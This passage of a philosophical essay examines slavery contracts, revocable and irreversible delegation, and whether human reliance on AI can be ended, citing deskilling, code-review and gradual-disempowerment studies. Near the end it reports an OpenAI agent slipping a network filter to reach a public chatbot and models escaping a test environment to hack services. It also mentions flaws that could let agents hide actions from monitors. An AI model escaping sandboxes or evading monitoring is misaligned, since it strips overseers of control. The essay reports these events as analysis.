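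If exercising "any" of the powers of ownership were literally enough for slavery, most people with jobs would be slaves, since employers direct labour as owners do. The Australian judges avoided this result by considering how extensive the powers were, to distinguish slavery from harsh and exploitative employment. The treaty also separates slavery from forced labour. Its preamble, in Refworld's *Convention to Suppress the Slave Trade and Slavery*, refers to preventing forced labour from "developing into conditions analogous to slavery", so a person can be forced to work without being a slave. Bailey's contract would have been forced labour. A captor who also decides where someone sleeps, whom she sees and to whom he will sell her has broader powers. Breadth therefore sets apart the worst cases in international law, though an arrangement can be unlawful without it.

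Loss of legal standing is not necessary either. The women in Melbourne had the same right to go to court as anyone else in Australia, though they spoke little English and had reason to fear the immigration authorities. Consent also matters more outside the courts than these judgments suggest. *Voluntary slavery and the meaning of slavery* argues that the modern campaign against slavery concentrates on people who were tricked or seized, so people who agreed to an exploitative job often miss out on support for victims.

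### Powers of attorney: broad but revocable

In agency law, by contrast, people hand over a great deal and hardly anyone objects. A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, authorises another, the agent or attorney, to act in their name. In England, section 10 of the Powers of Attorney Act 1971 provides a form a few lines long that lets an attorney do anything the principal can lawfully do through an agent. This gives the attorney far more authority than most employment contracts give an employer, including the power to sell the principal's house, close her bank accounts and settle her lawsuits.

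The principal can normally revoke the power whenever she likes. If she promised the attorney a year's work, she may owe him damages for ending it early, but he can no longer act for her. German law has a similar rule for mandates, in which someone agrees to look after another person's affairs without pay. Section 671 of the *German Civil Code*, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's official translation, lets the person who gave the mandate revoke it at any time. Section 675h gives bank customers a comparable right to end a payment contract, even one for a fixed period. The bank cannot demand more than a month's notice or charge them for leaving.

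Revoking a power of attorney does not undo what the attorney has already done. If he sold the principal's car on Monday and she revokes his power on Tuesday, the buyer keeps the car. German rules on settling securities trades likewise set a point after which nobody can withdraw an order. This is Mill's distinction between doing one thing and continuing to do something. A revocable power can therefore still lead to irreversible losses.

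Delegation also differs from service in that the principal keeps the power she gives her attorney. She can still sell the car herself and, unlike a slave, she owes him no obedience. This is a second reason, apart from revocation, why the law can allow an agent such broad authority. That reason would no longer hold if the agent acted so quickly, or controlled so much, that the principal never had a chance to decide anything herself.

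Powers given as security are an exception. Suppose a baker borrows money to buy a shop and authorises the lender to sell it in her name if she stops paying. If she could revoke this authority just before the sale, it would be useless to the lender. Under section 4 of the 1971 Act, a person who gives a power cannot revoke it without the holder's consent if the document describes it as irrevocable and it was given to secure the holder's interest in property or an obligation owed to the holder. The power lasts only as long as that interest or obligation does.

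This exception is not a concession to permanence, because the lender is not really the baker's agent. He holds the power to protect his own money. It concerns only one shop and does not let him tell her what to do next. She can end it without his agreement by repaying the loan.

A lasting power of attorney is harder to reconcile with the importance of being able to revoke authority. An ordinary English power lapses when the principal loses the mental capacity to make decisions, which is when many people need an agent most. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a lasting power continues. A woman with dementia may have given her son authority over her money, her care and where she lives, and she can no longer revoke it. His authority is both broad and, for her, permanent. Legislators therefore added other protections. She must have chosen him while she had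 capacity, and he must act in her best interests. If he does not, someone else can complain on her behalf, and the Court of Protection can remove him.

### Decisions that no agent can make

The law lets a principal give an agent very broad powers if the principal can revoke them, but it closes some decisions to agents however easily they could be dismissed. Under section 27 of the Mental Capacity Act, nobody may consent to marriage, sexual relations or a child's adoption, among other things, on behalf of a person who lacks capacity. Section 29 adds voting in an election for public office or in a referendum. If a woman with dementia cannot understand what marriage is, her son cannot consent to a marriage for her, even if he is sure she would have been happy.

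Importance does not explain which decisions are on the list, since the son can refuse life-sustaining treatment for his mother if the document expressly says so, but he cannot decide how she votes for the parish council.

A better explanation is that somebody has to decide about treatment, since the doctors must either give it or withhold it, whereas she can remain unmarried and not vote without anyone deciding for her. Consent to marriage or sex also matters mainly because it is the person's own, so an agent's consent would not give her what consent is supposed to protect. Voting involves the public interest as well, because if attorneys could vote for everyone whose affairs they managed, a care-home owner might control a council seat.

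An agent can still deliver a decision that someone else has made. British voters who will be away on polling day can appoint a proxy to mark the ballot paper, and in *Apt v Apt* (1947) the English Court of Appeal recognised a marriage in Buenos Aires at which a representative stood in for the bride, who was in London. She had already chosen her husband and had authorised the representative to marry her to him. An uncle authorised to choose his niece's husband, by contrast, would be making the decision. The ban on deciding someone else's vote is harder to enforce, since the ballot is secret and nobody can check whether a proxy followed instructions.

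Outside such personal and public matters, the rule against delegating is often only a default. Section 38 of the German Civil Code prevents members of an association from delegating their membership rights, but section 40 lets the association's articles provide otherwise. A gardening club can therefore allow its treasurer to vote for absent members. The articles cannot remove members' right to leave under section 39, though they can require members to wait until the end of the financial year or give up to two years' notice.

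## Testing the features one at a time and together

A gardening club that requires two years' notice makes leaving slow, but it has little control over its members' lives and they can still sue it. Few people would compare it to slavery. To find out which of the three features matters, we can go through their combinations and ask which ones liberals object to.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick warns that this method has limits, because the more closely an example resembles the disputed case, the more our opinion of that case affects how we judge the example. A man who becomes a slave for ten years may seem wronged partly because he reminds us of a slave for life. Cases that remind us less of slavery, such as a trust or the appointment of an agent, are therefore better evidence.

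### Nine arrangements

A ten-year term as someone's chattel (movable property) has the same three features as ordinary slavery, because permanence includes long fixed terms. The table lists it separately to test whether length matters. In an irrevocable trust, a person gives assets to trustees to manage for someone else and cannot take them back. The slave who may walk away has agreed that his master may order him to do anything and that he will never go to court, but the agreement ends when he leaves the house.

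| Arrangement | Permanent? | Total? | Standing lost? | Which features would condemn it on their own? | Do liberals object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary job | No | No | No | None | No |
| An irrevocable trust over a fifth of one's assets | Yes | No | No | Permanence | No |
| A general agent one can dismiss | No | Yes | No | Breadth | No |
| A waiver of the right to sue one party, which one can cancel | No | No | Against that party | Loss of standing | Only if it covers serious wrongs |
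| Lifelong total service with access to the courts | Yes | Yes | No | Permanence, breadth | Yes |
| Playing the organ every Sunday for life, with no right to sue the parish | Yes | No | Against the parish | Permanence, loss of standing | Yes, mildly |
| A slave who may walk away | No | Yes | Yes | Breadth, loss of standing | To the loss of standing, not to the service |
| A ten-year term as a chattel | For ten years | Yes | Yes | All three | Yes |
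| Chattel slavery | Yes | Yes | Yes | All three | Yes |

The last column draws on the laws already described and on *Illiberal Libertarians* (Freeman 2001). Samuel Freeman, an American political philosopher, says that no liberal government would enforce an agreement to become a slave, an indentured servant or a permanent member of a religious sect. But liberals let people live as master and subordinate "to nearly any degree they choose", provided the subordinate can leave at any time. Whether a waiver is enforceable depends on what it covers. A climber may agree not to sue her gym over a lost jacket, but in Britain a business cannot use its terms to escape liability for negligently injuring a customer.

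Each single-feature theory gets at least one case wrong. If permanence were enough, liberals would have to object to a woman who puts a fifth of her savings in an irrevocable trust for her nephews. If breadth were enough, they would have to object to her appointing a general agent, even though she can dismiss him at any time. A theory based only on loss of legal standing permits too much, since it would allow the servitude of Pufendorf's lifelong servant, who keeps his.

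*Slaves, Gladiators, and Death* (Ramsay 2017) describes "obligation slavery", a contract close to that last case. The master has a right to whatever the slave can do, but the slave remains a person and keeps his rights against everyone else, even if he cannot use them until his master releases him. Ramsay thinks the contract is coherent but that liberals of all kinds would reject it as firmly as they reject historical slavery.

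If an arrangement were wrong only when it had all three features, lifelong total service would be excused too, but if any one feature were enough, both the trust and the agent would be condemned. Freeman's sect member shows why no rule based on these features alone will work. His membership is permanent, covers only part of his life and leaves him free to sue, so his row in the table would be identical to the trust's. Yet liberals enforce the trust and not the membership. We also need to ask what the person has handed over. The trust controls some money, whereas the sect controls what a person may believe and whom he may worship with.

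### "Completely and permanently"

Ten's phrase, "completely and permanently", fits the table better than any single feature. It explains why the trust and the agent are acceptable, since each meets only one of the two conditions. Taken literally, though, it is too strict to cover some contracts that liberals would not enforce. The ten-year chattel has not given up his freedom permanently, and a lifelong servant who keeps his Sunday afternoons has not given it up completely.

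It is better to treat permanence and breadth as matters of degree and multiply them. In the earlier illustration, where regret arrived after ten years on average, a slave and a Sunday organist both had 20.5 unwilling years over three decades. To account for breadth, we can multiply those years by the share of the person's waking time that the other party controls. The organist gives up three of 112 waking hours a week, so his 20.5 years shrink to about 0.55. A servant who obeys in everything but renews every year has 0.48 unwilling years, all at full breadth. A narrow commitment for life and a total one with an annual exit are therefore almost equal on this measure. The ten-year chattel has about 3.7 weighted unwilling years, and the thirty-year slave has 20.5.

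Breadth and permanence multiply, so if either is close to zero, the result is too. If they were added instead, appointing a general agent would always be partway to slavery, however easy he was to dismiss.

Counting hours leaves out what a master may do to a person, since the ten-year chattel's total is the same whether or not his master may beat him. Ramsay also describes a person who has filled all his time with separate contracts to different people. He is as busy as a slave and can make no new agreements, but he has no master, so nobody can decide to make him do something else. Kantians have no objection to his position.

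In *The Tale of the Slave*, from the same book, Nozick (1974) varies the conditions of slavery one at a time. The first slave is at the mercy of a brutal master. The next master beats his slaves only for breaking stated rules, and later ones share things out fairly, require only three days' work a week, or let the slaves work in the city and send back three-sevenths of their wages. By the end, 10,000 people are in charge and count the slave's vote along with their own. Nozick asks which step made it no longer the tale of a slave. He wants readers to notice how much the last case resembles citizenship in a democracy that taxes its members.

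The tale steadily reduces the master's discretion and the breadth of his control, but the slave may not leave at any step. This suggests that none of the steps ended the slavery, which would answer Nozick's question. It also suggests that the comparison with citizens is weak on this point, since most democracies let people emigrate.

### Deep autonomy

Sneddon would not accept that the wrong consists in how much time a person spends serving unwillingly. He distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. Someone has shallow autonomy when he acts on a desire he is content to have, such as a desire for a cup of coffee. Deep autonomy, or self-rule, means asking whether one's desires are worth having and what values to live by, and then living accordingly.

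Shallow autonomy, which concerns particular choices, and self-rule, which concerns how one lives, can each exist without the other. A man may happily drink coffee for forty years without ever considering whether it deserves a place in his life. Letting a doctor choose one's treatment may even serve self-rule, because people need their health to live as they have decided to live. Where the two conflict, Sneddon thinks we should protect self-rule, and he defends seat-belt laws and fluoride in the water supply on the same ground. Choosing to sell oneself can be autonomous in the shallow sense while giving up the right to self-rule.

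Sneddon argues that nobody can give up that right because of where it comes from. Adults have it because their brains enable them to reflect on their lives and direct them. He also relies on a widely held principle that two people cannot differ in moral status unless they differ in some other respect. Signing a contract does not change the seller's brain, so he still has the same capacities as his buyer and the same claim to run his own life. A state that upheld the sale would be treating equals unequally, even though the seller had agreed to it.

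This explains why consent makes so little difference to liberals here. But an employee's brain does not change when she signs a contract either, and Sneddon does not think employment is unjust. He would presumably say that she has handed over some decisions but kept the right to direct her life as a whole. We then need to know how many decisions a person can hand over, and for how long, before losing that right, so the answer again depends on breadth and permanence.

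The operation that makes someone permanently obedient is a harder case for Sneddon. He allows suicide because death destroys the capacity for self-rule, so no right remains for anyone to violate. The operation also destroys that capacity, so by the same reasoning the patient would have no right left against his master. The law would then wrong him less than it wrongs an ordinary slave who still longs to escape, which seems backwards.

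### A sale that violates no right

Sneddon assumes that a person cannot dispose of the right to run his own life, but Nozick denies this. At the end of his book, Nozick describes a utopia in which people may found and join whatever communities they like, and he asks whether it is consistent to fix that framework forever. He compares this to asking whether a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, and answers, "I believe that it would." He adds that the system would also let a person bind himself permanently never to make such a sale.

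Nozick's remark about slavery is quite direct, but some of his admirers doubt that he meant it. Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) blames the idea on incautious critics and says that when Nozick imagines people selling off rights over themselves, he is telling a story about how states become powerful. That is a fair account of the story, but the remark about slavery comes in a later chapter. Roderick Long's *Slavery contracts and inalienable rights* reports that libertarians are divided on the question, and that Long's academic colleagues assume he accepts slave contracts because Nozick is the only libertarian most of them have read.

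Nozick's claim is also narrower than it sounds. Peter Vallentyne, in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, takes him to be concerned only with enforceable duties that people owe to individuals. Nozick could therefore think that selling oneself is foolish or degrading, and that a decent person would refuse to buy, while still holding that the buyer violates no one's rights.

Kershnar (2003), in *A Liberal Argument for Slavery*, argues that a person can waive both the right not to be enslaved and the right not to provide others with benefits, which people already waive whenever they work for someone. If each waiver is voluntary and neither violates a right, he argues, the two together do not violate one either. Liberals start from a presumption that people may make what contracts they like, so he thinks they should permit a slavery contract. He doubts that the contract is clearly exploitative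 and denies that agreeing to it must be irrational. It might have bad results, but he thinks a liberal cannot forbid it for that reason alone.

This argument has force. Liberals let people box, join dangerous expeditions and give away their savings, usually without asking for proof that it will turn out well. The economist Walter Block gives the example of a parent who needs a million dollars to save his child and has nothing to sell except himself. If the sale is unenforceable, he won't find a buyer, and his child may die.

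Kershnar also suggests that the state might give up its claim to punish an offender harshly if he agrees to become a slave. Suppose that a man faces life in prison and would rather serve a family in their house. Prison would last as long and control his days just as closely, so the two options do not differ in permanence or breadth. Most liberals would still refuse to hand him over. The remaining differences are that a prisoner can complain to a court and that his guards may not use him for their own benefit. So loss of legal standing can matter even when it is not what makes most slave contracts objectionable.

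Kershnar's argument is weakest in its use of the word "waive". A boxer waives his right not to be hit, but if he stops the fight in the third round, his opponent may not go on hitting him. If the right not to be enslaved works the same way, the slave can take back his waiver tomorrow, and his master has bought very little. Kershnar needs a waiver that still holds after the person has changed his mind. Feinberg thought such waivers were possible, but liberals who reject slave contracts deny this, so saying that the right can be waived does not settle the dispute. In *Interview with Walter Block on Voluntary Slavery*, Kinsella raises a similar doubt from the libertarian side when he asks Block what is stolen if the parent takes the money and then breaks the deal.

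Freeman replies to Nozick that it is their own affair if two people live as master and servant by choice, but a master who asks for an enforceable right is asking other people to treat the servant as property even if she objects. Freeman imagines sheltering a runaway who signed the contract when she was young and desperate and whose owner has abused her. If the contract is valid, he is guilty of receiving stolen goods as well as of helping her escape. If her owner hires her out for sex, it is unclear whether it could still legally count as rape when she refuses but her owner consents.

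Nozick could answer that every contract makes demands on outsiders, since a neighbour may not help a borrower hide a car from the bank. In *Voluntary Slavery*, Frederick adds that the parties could pay the costs of enforcement themselves. He also thinks that other people's distress is too weak a reason for a ban, because some people are distressed by interracial couples, and he cites Archard (1990), *Freedom Not to be Free*, on third-party effects. But Freeman's objection does not depend on cost or distress. Unlike the car, the runaway is a person asking for her life back, and her neighbours have a duty to refuse her.

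Freeman and Nozick disagree about very little until she asks to leave. Both would let her serve on whatever terms she likes for as long as she wants to.

### Being able to take control back

This suggests that liberals object to losing the ability to resume control of one's own life, though this is an inference from the cases and none of the writers discussed so far puts it quite this way. Permanence takes away the right to resume control, and breadth takes away the means, such as savings, a home, outside friends and practice in making decisions. Loss of standing leaves the person with no one to appeal to if the other side refuses to give up control.

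On this view the features matter because of what they do to that ability, so each can be present without doing harm. The woman who set up the trust can never recover the fifth she gave away, but she runs her life with the rest. If she had put everything she owned and would ever earn into the trust, she would still have the right to change her plans but not the means. German law makes a similar distinction. Section 311b of the Civil Code lets a person give away everything she now owns, if a notary records the agreement, but voids any promise to hand over her future property. Nozick's man who vows never to sell himself also gives something up forever, but he loses no control over his life.

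The principal of a general agent keeps the right to dismiss him, can usually manage without him, and can go to court if he carries on regardless. The lifelong servant can also go to court, but has no claim to make there. The organist permanently gives up only his Sundays, which may be why liberals would refuse to enforce his promise without being greatly alarmed by it. Freeman makes a similar point about professional athletes, who can retire and take up another career at any time, even if their contracts stop them from playing the same sport for another team.

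A slave who may leave but has no legal standing can do so only if his master doesn't lock the door, so he has less ability to leave than it seems. If he has also handed over his savings, he has nowhere to go. Liberals would let the household carry on, but they would hear his case if he brought one, whatever he had signed.

The ten-year chattel is supposed to get his freedom back on a known date. Ramsay notes that someone who agrees to mow a lawn has full control of himself again when the lawn is done. The chattel has no assurance of regaining that control, because he cannot complain if his master refuses to release him.

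Total but revocable servility is a serious objection to this proposal. Frederick mentions Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who finds his fulfilment in serving a gentleman he believes to be worthy. Stevens could give notice whenever he liked. Suppose he also let his employer choose his friends, his opinions and his bedtime, but kept the right to leave and had a pension and a good lawyer. The proposal implies that nothing is wrong with this arrangement, yet many people would think he was treating himself as less than his employer's equal.

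Liberals can agree with them and still leave Stevens alone. Mill's critics have accused him of inconsistency for condemning the life of a servile wife while holding that the state should not take sides between ways of living. Fuchs, in *Autonomy, Slavery, and Mill's Critique of Paternalism* (2001), defends him by reading his views on both the wife and the slave contract as consistently utilitarian. A simpler defence is that disapproving of how someone lives is different from refusing to enforce a contract. The proposal explains the refusal, but it doesn't fully explain what is bad about servility.

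One reason to worry about Stevens is that abilities fade when people don't use them. After thirty years he may be unable to choose a flat or say what he would like for dinner, and then his pension and his lawyer will not help him much. Having to manage alone for one month a year would help him more than another clause in his contract.

Suicide is the other difficulty, because it destroys the ability to resume control more thoroughly than any contract does, yet many liberals permit it. Richard Doerflinger, a critic of assisted suicide whom Sneddon discusses, argues that people who value freedom cannot consistently prefer death, which leaves no freedom, to slavery, which leaves a little. He would be right if the only objection to selling oneself into slavery were the loss of the ability to resume control.

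The proposal therefore needs another condition, because the dead man has lost control of his life without anyone else gaining it. The objection should be to agreements that put another party in control of a continuing life and leave the person unable to take that control back. This still rules out the operation that makes a patient obedient to a master. It does not rule out the brain surgery that Feinberg's patients choose to end their rages, since nobody takes control of them afterwards. Nor does it rule out the lasting power of attorney held by the son of the mother with dementia, because her illness took away her control and the document only determined who would act for her.

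The change makes the proposal less simple, because losing the ability is now only half of the objection and the domination that Pettit describes is the other half. Anyone who thinks, as Arneson does, that wasting a life is itself a wrong will say that the proposal still leaves out what is worst about some suicides.

Sneddon gives an example that the revised version also fails to explain. He thinks there is something deeply respectful about freeing a dying slave who has perhaps an hour to live and is too weak to use his freedom. The slave regains no useful control, and his master had probably already stopped giving him orders. If freeing him still matters, as it seems to, then part of the wrong was that the law denied he was entitled to run his own life, even when he could no longer do so.

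## Whether reliance on AI can be ended in practice

People who rely on AI can end up like Sneddon's dying slave, with a right they can no longer use, even though they never gave it up. Suppose a woman lets an AI assistant write her letters, manage her money and plan her work. Her reliance is formally revocable, because she can cancel the subscription at any time and no court would make her resume it. It is practically revocable only if she can stop without more hardship than she can bear, and after five years she may not be able to.

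Mill's remedy of refusing enforcement would not help her, because nobody is holding her to anything. If she cannot stop relying on AI, it is because of changes in her skills, her wishes, the people who used to do the work, or the competitors she has to keep up with. Researchers have measured some of these changes, but seldom for long enough to show whether they last.

### Skills that fade and skills that never form

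The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that had begun to use software to mark possible polyps on the video. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the study covered only colonoscopies done without the software. Nineteen experienced doctors performed 795 of these in the three months before the software arrived and 648 in the three months after. They found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 per cent of the later ones.

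That is a fall of about a fifth. It remained after the researchers adjusted for other variables, but the study was not randomised. It compared three months before with three months after in one country, so changes in season or in the mix of patients could have contributed to the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested how doctors perform after AI software is taken away. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of procedures in the first phase, 39.5 per cent in the second and 36.3 per cent in the third. The six experienced doctors' rates hardly changed, at 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent. After adjustment, neither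 group's rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last.

The trial could have missed a modest change in either direction. Two of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 procedures in the last phase, and the patients had changed by then. Still, the two studies need not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the software on some patients when researchers measured their work on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. On average, their last phase came about six months after the middle one for the less experienced doctors and about four months after it for the others, so if they are right, recovery takes months at most. But they did not measure unaided work during the middle phase, so we do not know whether these doctors had lost any skill. They also discuss a three-year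 study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after the software arrived and the strongest doctors improved faster.

The Polish doctors kept doing part of the work themselves, but their unaided detection still fell. If that result holds up, a continuous period without the software may protect a skill better than occasional practice, though neither study compared the two.

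Not every lost skill matters. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) does not treat someone with GPS as less in control of her life because she can no longer navigate by the stars. A skill matters more if people need it to tell when the machine is wrong. A doctor who can't find polyps unaided will not know which ones the software has missed.

The problem is different for someone who never learned the skill. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, notes that records of AI use show what people produced, not whether they became better at producing it alone. Controlled experiments do measure unaided ability, but in narrow groups, and the results vary a great deal with how people use the AI. Fan claims only that present measurements cannot settle whether AI has eroded learning across the population. The Norwegian trial fits this cautious view. The less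 experienced doctors did better with the software, but the trial found no lasting gain or loss from having used it.

### When nobody is left to do the work

A firm can lose a skill when the workers who have it leave, even if none of them forgets it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process of "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect AI to take over a kind of work, employers stop training staff for it and students stop choosing it, which makes the takeover more likely. The paper argues for this effect but does not measure it.

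Suppose a hypothetical insurer once had 45 people who could settle claims, and each can train two recruits a year, who can then train others. If the insurer keeps n people, it will have n × 3^t after t years of rebuilding. With five left, it is back to 45 in two years. With one left, it takes about three and a half. With none, it has to hire from its rivals, and if they have also let their staff go, it has to start with people who have never seen the job done well. The last few employees are therefore worth much more to the firm than the claims they settle, and comparing their wages with the price of the software leaves this out.

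Some training also takes longer than a year. According to earlier research that Pedersen and colleagues cite, a trainee needs 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women to reach adequate detection. The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial recorded roughly 100 a year. At that pace a hospital would need at least three years to train a replacement, though doctors may also do procedures that the trial didn't count.

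### More output than people can read

Even a firm that keeps all its staff may lose track of what its AI has produced. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company roughly reached the target in the tenth month, when it labelled about 90 per cent of the changes as AI-written.

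The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

People at the company were reviewing more changes than before, but the total had grown faster. If 32 per cent of a volume 3.1 times as large went unreviewed, then each month nobody read about as many changes as the company used to make in total.

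The code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that such measures miss many defects and give little indication of how easy the code will be to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was keen on AI and set no limit on what its engineers could spend on it. For control, the important question is whether people could work on the code without AI. He and colleagues cite one mildly reassuring controlled experiment, in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it.

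Evidence on how often people review AI's work is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting by contributor removed the gap, so it may be due more to who uses AI than to what AI does. Review was rarest, below 30 per cent, among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, but they had received fewer reviews than others even before AI agents existed. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most changes people made with AI closed without any explicit review, and that about two-thirds came from contributors who did not own the code.

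A company can restore review for new work immediately by accepting no more changes than its staff can read. Clearing the backlog takes longer. Suppose the company in the study continued at its April 2026 rate for a year. If everyone then stopped writing new code, its enlarged pool of reviewers, working at their old pace, would need about nine months to read the backlog. It would probably take longer, because the typical change had grown from 35 lines to 61.

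### Attachment and deference

The people discussed so far would like to be able to stop relying on AI, but reliance can also change what people want. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgements, or lead her to hand over decisions that ought to express her own values.

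Severe forms of each occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people asked about relationships or their health. Some users asked for romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and seem to have sent them almost unaltered. Others called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. A few users later regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me".

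The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, since they could see single conversations but not what people did next. A user who let Claude write every message may have stopped within days. Among conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential for harm became more common, but the researchers could not say why, and the people who submit ratings may have changed.

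Users also rated these conversations more highly than others. They could leave whenever they liked, so by Mill's reasoning the ratings suggest that the conversations suited them. But a thumbs-up reflects how a conversation felt when it ended, and some of the regret came after users had sent the message. Sharma and colleagues worry about deference that leaves people acting against their own values. They do not treat deference as bad in itself, since adults sometimes choose to let others lead.

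Being able to cancel an AI assistant does little for a user who doesn't want to. The earlier calculation of unwilling years would count her as willing throughout. She could arrange in advance to spend a month without the assistant, much as the patient with bipolar disorder arranges her own treatment, and then decide whether to go back. How long people take to recover their own judgement is unknown, and a study of single conversations cannot measure it. People may also come to resist AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists attachment to AI alongside reactance, the tendency to resist perceived pressure.

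### Competitors who carry on

Someone may want to stop using AI, and still have the skills to work without it, but be unable to afford the lost output. He and colleagues' preferred estimate is that AI raised each developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. If stopping reversed this, output would fall by about a third while rivals kept their gains. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI, and because output was measured by the number of changes, which is only a rough measure of useful work. In code from before 2022, the gain was about 12 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the company could probably stop using AI there with little loss of output.

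An individual engineer may have less choice than the firm. He et al. report that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. An engineer there could stop using AI only by giving up the job.

Kulveit and colleagues think this pressure will grow because, as AI gets better at investing, purchasing and planning, firms that insist on close human oversight will lose business to firms that don't. A firm that adopted AI last month would lose nearly as much business by returning to close oversight as one that adopted it years ago, because the loss depends on what its rivals are doing. Practising the old skills will therefore not remove the loss. Only an agreement or a law that also binds the rivals would do that, and it would take as long as the rivals or legislators took to agree.

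### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stopped part of its work twice in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold, but continued smaller-scale training. The company said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total, but estimated that monitoring alone used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

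The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. OpenAI had given an agent a search task with a stored copy of the web and no internet access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the agent found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, it sent 18 requests for help with the task, and the automatic shutdown did not work. Staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI abandoned that run for good and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further.

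OpenAI's pause lasted eleven days. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the day before that disclosure, two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had described weaknesses found in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

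The case shows that a company can stop a large part of its most valuable work within days if it is alarmed enough. It also shows that a right to stop depends on equipment that can fail, as the automatic shutdown did. But the work was interrupted for only eleven days, with the conditions for restarting set at the outset. That was too short for staff or customers to leave, so we can learn little from it about what a company would lose by ending such work permanently.

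OpenAI also kept using AI during its pause. It had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its own systems, and it relied partly on their findings in deciding that it could safely restart. In August it had said that it expected models to do most of its security work before long, including defence against other models. It was also concerned about competition. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to prepare for the same kind of development "happening outside of OpenAI".

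### Losing influence by small steps

Kulveit and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to whole societies. They think economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that institutions need people to work, so those who run them benefit from keeping people healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI does the work more cheaply, this second reason fades, and people lose much of the income and bargaining power that made their deliberate choices count. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies, for example, has less reason to listen to its citizens.

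Losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to resist losing it in another, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits to sway politicians and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. The loss might be hard to notice, since people could be getting richer as it happens.

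Nobody chooses permanent reliance on AI as a whole, and each step towards it may be reversible when someone takes it. A hospital can replace its radiologists with software and hire new ones later, provided that other hospitals still train them. Once every hospital has replaced its radiologists, none can go back, because nobody is training new ones. There is no single contract for a court to refuse to uphold, as there is in Mill's example of a person who sells himself into slavery.

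*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, gives the fullest reply. It argues that people who stop earning wages will still own the companies and the machines, so the income will go to human owners. If AI systems earn money too, governments can tax it. The post takes seriously the danger that this would leave a few people with enormous power, but argues that it would not disempower everyone. It adds that the leaders of a few countries and AI companies would have good reason to cooperate before they lost control.

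This reply is strongest against the claim that all human beings will lose their influence. It offers less to people who don't own the AI systems, because they would be just as unable to take back control if power had passed to a few owners. Ownership may also protect the owners less than it seems to. The post suggests that an owner could keep up with competitors by letting his AI systems make money without oversight. He could still dismiss them, but he would not know when to. The post accepts that the argument depends on AI systems that faithfully serve their owners.

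It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent and a well-designed AI might govern better. Hare might have agreed, but Pettit would say that good decisions are not enough if people cannot dismiss whoever makes them.

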